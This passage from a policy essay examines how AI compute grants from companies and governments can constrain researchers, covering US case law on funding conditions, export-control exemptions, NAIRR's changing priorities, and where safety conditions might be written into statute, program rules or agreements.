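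The Genesis consortium might help such methods spread. The Department of Energy plans working groups where companies and academics can collaborate on subjects including AI model development and validation. If a group agreed on a good test for dangerous capabilities, its members would already have staff who knew how to run it. But members could still ignore the results or test only models they expected to pass. Companies can also keep their improvements secret, so practices may spread more easily from universities to companies than the reverse.

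An evaluator could test whether a grant had any influence by checking when each developer adopted a method and whether it hired people from the funded project or used their code. Developers without such contact would provide a comparison, although they might have read the same papers.

### When AI companies set the terms

AI companies also award compute grants, and they set the terms that outside researchers have to accept. Some run their own programs, and some contribute to public ones such as the NAIRR Pilot.

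The table compares two current programs with OpenAI's decision in 2019 to share the full GPT-2 before its public release.

| Program | Who can take part | Vetting | Use and publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's TPU Research Cloud | Researchers, including people outside universities | Google approves applicants and expects them to follow its AI Principles | Google expects them to share their research and asks for feedback on its hardware |
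| NAIRR Pilot, with resources from companies and agencies | US researchers and educators; small firms need a federal grant | The program reviews requests | Results must be "open and publishable" |
| OpenAI's early access to GPT-2 | Four research organisations | Long negotiations with OpenAI | Some signed agreements limiting them to non-commercial use |

Google's terms favour publication, and none of the programs in the table has a published rule against criticising the donor. But a company can still limit criticism by turning down a project that seems likely to embarrass it, or by offering access to an older model. Its ordinary usage rules might also forbid the attacks that a safety researcher needs to try.

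Researchers may also censor themselves. Recipients who hope to get more compute have a reason to stay on good terms with the company as well as to keep their promises. A doctoral student whose thesis depends on another year of free credits might leave out a result unflattering to the company, even if nobody has threatened to withdraw the credits. The company may never learn that it influenced what the student published.

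These cases offer little direct evidence, and it is mixed. According to Aaron Gokaslan, Google's staff wanted the Brown students to release their copy of GPT-2 quietly, but the team published a post about it anyway. Google also advertises Ross Wightman's work in PyTorch, which suggests some tolerance. But neither project aimed to find faults in a Google product. Most programs report so little about their results that outsiders cannot tell how often critical projects apply, win support or get published.

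Researchers have much more independence when they can download a model. When Fasano and colleagues tested GLM-5.3's safeguards for Anthropic, Z.ai could not have stopped them by closing an account or refusing credits, because it had already released the weights. A researcher who studies a closed model needs the company's continued permission, and the company's staff may be able to see which weaknesses the researcher is looking for.

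A company can still reasonably ask outside researchers to protect any weights they receive and to keep a working attack secret until it has had time to fix the flaw. But the company might use the secrecy term to delay publication of a finding that is merely embarrassing. An agreement could prevent this by limiting the delay to 90 days, applying it only to the details an attacker would need, and giving the company no power to edit the conclusions.

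It would also help if the donor didn't choose the recipients. Companies could give credits to a public program, which would select the projects and hear complaints about lost access. NAIRR already reviews requests for resources that companies donate. The Genesis consortium could play a similar role because it is meant to be a single access point for its members' resources. An outside organisation, RTI International, runs it through a partnership with the Department of Energy. This arrangement would protect critics only if the donor committed its credits for a fixed period and let the program decide who used them, even when it chose researchers the company would have turned down.

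## Legal limits and changes of policy

A company that gives away compute can choose projects and set terms largely as it likes, because the First Amendment to the US Constitution restrains governments, not private donors. A federal agency can refuse a researcher compute, but it can't use a grant to control everything the researcher says. Its political leaders also change every few years, and new ones may not want to keep their predecessors' conditions. The United States illustrates both problems, because its courts have ruled on research grants and its public compute program has already passed from one administration to another.

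### Terms for the project and terms for the recipient

In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld a strict limit on speech in a federal family planning program. The program's rules barred staff on funded projects from counselling patients about abortion as a method of family planning. The court held that a government may define the limits of a program it pays for, and that a clinic that dislikes the limits can decline the money. The rules left clinics free to advocate abortion through separate programs, but applied to any of their own money that clinics had to contribute to the funded project. By the same reasoning, a university that adds its own staff and data to a publicly supported training run can't expect that part of the work to be exempt from the grant's terms.

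The court reached the opposite result in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International, Inc.* (2013). Congress had offered billions of dollars to organisations fighting HIV/AIDS abroad. Recipients could not spend the money on promoting prostitution, which nobody challenged, and they had to have a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Several groups wanted to stay neutral, partly because they needed to work with prostitutes to prevent infections. The court struck down the required policy by six votes to two, since a group can't profess a belief while spending federal money and then claim neutrality in its other work. The government suggested that groups could speak through separate affiliates, but the court replied that a group closely identified with its affiliate could do this "only at the price of evident hypocrisy".

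Chief Justice Roberts admitted that the line between the two kinds of condition "is hardly clear", because a government can describe almost any demand as part of its program. Most openness conditions seem legally safe. A duty to publish the results of a funded training run concerns the project and requires researchers to report their own findings, not to adopt an official opinion. A duty to test the model before release is similar. A public program would face more legal risk if it made recipients declare that open weights are good or bad for society. Google can ask users of its free chips to follow its AI Principles, but a federal agency that did the same should only set rules of conduct for the funded work.

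These cases also affect whether one grant can bind a whole institution, as NIH grants did under its rules on recombinant DNA. Those rules mainly govern how laboratories handle organisms. A similar rule for AI could probably require a university to store all its powerful models securely. A ban on publishing would be much legally riskier, because it would resemble a law that the Supreme Court struck down in 1984. Under that law, a broadcaster that got 1% of its income from federal grants could not air editorials, even with its own money.

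### A government veto over publication

The closest case to a duty to withhold AI results is *Board of Tr. of Leland Stanford Un. v. Sullivan* (1991), which the US District Court for the District of Columbia decided four months after *Rust*. An NIH institute offered two universities about $1.5 million each for five years of research on an artificial heart. Researchers had to give 45 days' notice before publishing preliminary findings, and the government's contracting officer could block publication. If the researchers disputed the decision, the officer had another 60 days to rule. Stanford objected to the clause, so the institute withdrew the contract and gave it to St. Louis University.

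Judge Harold Greene found the clause unconstitutional for two reasons. It bound the researchers themselves, so they could not discuss the findings without permission even on their own time or at a private donor's expense. It was also too vague, because it let the officer block findings that "could create erroneous conclusions which might threaten public health or safety", or that might have adverse effects on the agency. Greene asked how likely the threat had to be, and whether an officer with no scientific training would judge it. He thought a careful researcher would publish nothing the officer had not cleared. The restraint was temporary, but that made no difference to him. He ordered the government to give Stanford the contract without the clause.

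This is one trial judge's decision, and other courts need not follow it. But the Supreme Court had said in *Rust* that vague or overbroad funding conditions are a particular problem at universities, so a grantor should take the case seriously.

A panel with the power to stop a university from releasing its model would hold a similar veto. That veto would be easier for the grantor to defend if it covered only the weights and specific details such as working exploits, relied on test scores agreed before training, and left the team free to discuss everything else. Weights are also harder to classify as speech than a paper, since nobody reads them to learn what the author thinks. The exception clause proposed earlier for dangerous models is legally safer because the recipient asks for the delay. If a grantor used the same wording, "serious harm substantially easier", to block a paper against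 the researchers' wishes, a judge might well raise the same questions Greene did.

Stanford did not contest the parts of the clause that protected patients' personal information and proprietary data, so the judge did not rule on them. Stanford's choice suggests that universities will accept narrow limits with an obvious purpose.

### Grants cancelled in 2025 and 2026

Recent rulings mostly concern grants that the government cut off. In April 2025 the Trump administration sent Harvard a list of demands about its governance and academic practices, and froze more than $2.2 billion in research grants when the university refused. Harvard argued that this was retaliation for its speech. According to the *Opinion and Order on Summary Judgment* (2025), it also argued that the government had not followed the procedures in civil rights law or explained how cutting research would reduce antisemitism.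 Judge Allison Burroughs found that the government had retaliated against Harvard, coerced it and imposed unconstitutional conditions. She ordered the government to lift the freeze. The government has appealed, according to ACE, a higher education association that supports Harvard.

The Ninth Circuit's *Thakur v. Trump* (2026) is useful to grant designers because it separates two kinds of complaint. Three agencies, including NSF, had ended grants to University of California researchers with form letters. Some researchers complained that the letters gave no proper reasons. The appeals court held that this complaint was in essence a contract claim, which an ordinary federal trial court probably could not hear, so it reversed the order that had restored those researchers' grants.

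The court upheld the order for researchers who had lost their grants because of their perceived views on diversity or environmental justice. NSF had used keyword searches to help choose which grants to end. The court accepted that a government may create or close a program, but held that punishing disfavoured viewpoints within an existing program probably violates the First Amendment.

The Department of Justice replied in its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* that competitive grants always involve judging ideas and that every new president changes the priorities. This argument has some force, because the National Endowment for the Humanities, one of the three agencies, funds about 900 of the 5,700 applications it receives each year under very broad criteria, and can hardly choose without favouring some ideas over others. But the Ninth Circuit's rule still lets agencies choose by general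 criteria such as quality. On 16 November 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, CBS News reported. The ruling, which is preliminary, therefore remains in place, but the Court has not endorsed it.

Under this reasoning, NSF could close a track for AI safety research or favour healthcare next year. It would struggle to defend searching project abstracts for warnings about AI and cancelling those allocations because officials disagreed with the warnings. Cancelling projects by critics who think the dangers are exaggerated would be just as hard to defend. A cut to a whole subject, such as interpretability, is harder to challenge because its researchers hold many different views.

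The contract ruling may matter more in practice. The court that hears contract claims against the US government mainly awards money, which is little help to a team that needs its computing access restored before a doctoral student's funding runs out. It is also unclear how the ruling applies to compute, since the cases so far concern the government's obligation to pay money.

### Why a duty to withhold can bring in export controls

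US export rules cover technical information as well as goods. If a researcher shows controlled technology to a foreign colleague in a California laboratory, the law treats this as an export to the colleague's country, and the university may need a licence. Universities avoid most of this burden through an exemption for fundamental research. The Export Administration Regulations define this as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared widely, and for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. The exemption covers results that the researchers intend and are free to publish.

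A safety condition can remove the exemption. For example, if a university accepts compute on terms that let the grantor block publication of a new method for finding software flaws, the method no longer qualifies. If the method is on the government's control list, the university may then need licences before foreign students can work on it or a professor can send it to a co-author abroad. The exemption applies again once the restriction ends, but the students may have missed most of the project by then.

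Work that loses the exemption does not always need a licence, because many AI methods are not on the control list and the government has withdrawn its control on exporting certain model weights. Projects that combine AI with controlled subjects, such as parts of biology, chip design or cybersecurity, are more likely to need one. A short review to protect a patent or to remove confidential information supplied by a sponsor does not end the exemption.

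Some universities will refuse limits on publication whatever the research subject. Stanford University's *Openness in Research* policy says the university should not accept a grant that limits its freedom to disclose results. COGR's *Restrictions on Research Awards* (2008), a survey by an association of research universities, found that the Department of Defense was the largest source of troublesome clauses and warned that burdensome restrictions could lead universities to turn down research. A compute program that put a veto over publication in its standard terms could therefore lose many harmless projects. It would do better to keep the standard terms open and write a separate agreement for the few hazardous projects, so that the university's export office can check who may take part before the work begins.

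### How the aims of US public compute changed

President Biden's 2023 executive order led to the NAIRR pilot, which put safe and trustworthy AI first. When NSF launched the pilot, the White House science adviser linked it to the president's goal of advancing "responsible AI". President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the pilot continued, and by September 2025 it had grown to 14 partner agencies and 28 private-sector partners.

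The new administration gave NAIRR a different purpose. America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, recommended a "lean and sustainable" operation for NAIRR as one of its measures to encourage open-source and open-weight AI. In September, NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) called for an organisation to run the operations centre. It presents NAIRR as a way to maintain "unchallenged U.S. leadership in AI" and lists four goals: faster discovery and innovation, a larger AI workforce, more use of public and private resources, and progress in "AI interpretability, security, and trust".

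Safety therefore moved from the front of the program to the end of a list, in a narrower form. Its place on the list still matters, because it gives NSF staff a reason to support such research without waiting for new instructions. But it is a goal for the whole program and doesn't require recipients to do anything differently. The call also asks the centre to set security requirements for users while emphasising openness. This may have more practical effect, because the centre could use that task to write terms on protecting weights.

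Later programs, such as President Trump's Genesis Mission of November 2025, put science first. In August 2026 NSF announced $100 million for state and regional AI hubs, which it described in terms of scientific discovery and a skilled workforce.

These changes show that a program can continue after the order that created it is repealed, but lose the priorities that came with that order. They do not prove that officials have lost interest in safety, because an administration can fund safety research elsewhere, and some work on reliable scientific models would count as safety research even if it isn't called that.

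### Statute, program rules or individual agreement

A government that wants a condition to last has to decide where to write it.

| Place | Who can change it | How quickly | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | The legislature, usually with the approval of the president or governor | Often years | Depends on later funding, and technical details go out of date |
| Program rules | The agency | By the next call for applications | New leaders can drop the condition |
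| Individual agreement | Both parties together; either one can end it if the terms allow | Usually fixed until the award ends | Covers one recipient, and the next agreement may omit it |

Program rules are the easiest to improve or abandon. NAIRR's priority for safety projects lasted only one call for proposals, even though the president had not changed. The same flexibility is useful for technical details such as a list of required tests, which an agency may need to revise several times a year.

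For recipients who have already signed, an agreement protects a condition from later changes to the rules. A university that promised to release weights six months after its compute runs out is still bound if the agency loses interest, although nobody may enforce the promise. But a federal award can be less secure than an ordinary contract. US regulations let an agency include a term allowing it to end an award that no longer serves its priorities, and the Department of Justice relied on that rule to defend the grant cancellations. Even the agreement with the organisation that runs NAIRR makes continued funding contingent on "NAIRR priorities", and NSF will review the organisation's performance after two years.

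Statutes are the hardest to change, but they do not guarantee that any compute will exist. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a 2024 California bill that would have created CalCompute, a public computing cluster, and imposed safety duties on frontier developers. In September 2025 he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which sets up a consortium to design CalCompute and commits the project to AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable". A later governor acting alone cannot remove that commitment. But the law as signed included no money for machines, and its CalCompute section was to take effect only once the legislature provided funding. The law also left the terms of use to a report, due by 1 January 2027, that was to recommend how to choose users and projects. Any firm safety condition in CalCompute therefore depends on the state budget and that report as well as the statute.

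When the NAIRR pilot opened, IBM endorsed the CREATE AI Act, a bill to authorise the full program. Such a law could protect the program's existence and broad aims, but Congress would struggle to keep a list of dangerous-capability tests in it up to date.

A government can divide one condition among the statute, the program rules and the grant agreements. The statute could require outside tests before anyone releases a model trained with a very large public allocation. The program rules could define "very large" and list the tests, and each agreement could name the evaluators, the scores that trigger a response and the deadline for a decision. A new administration could then choose easier tests for future projects, but it would need the legislature's agreement to stop testing altogether.
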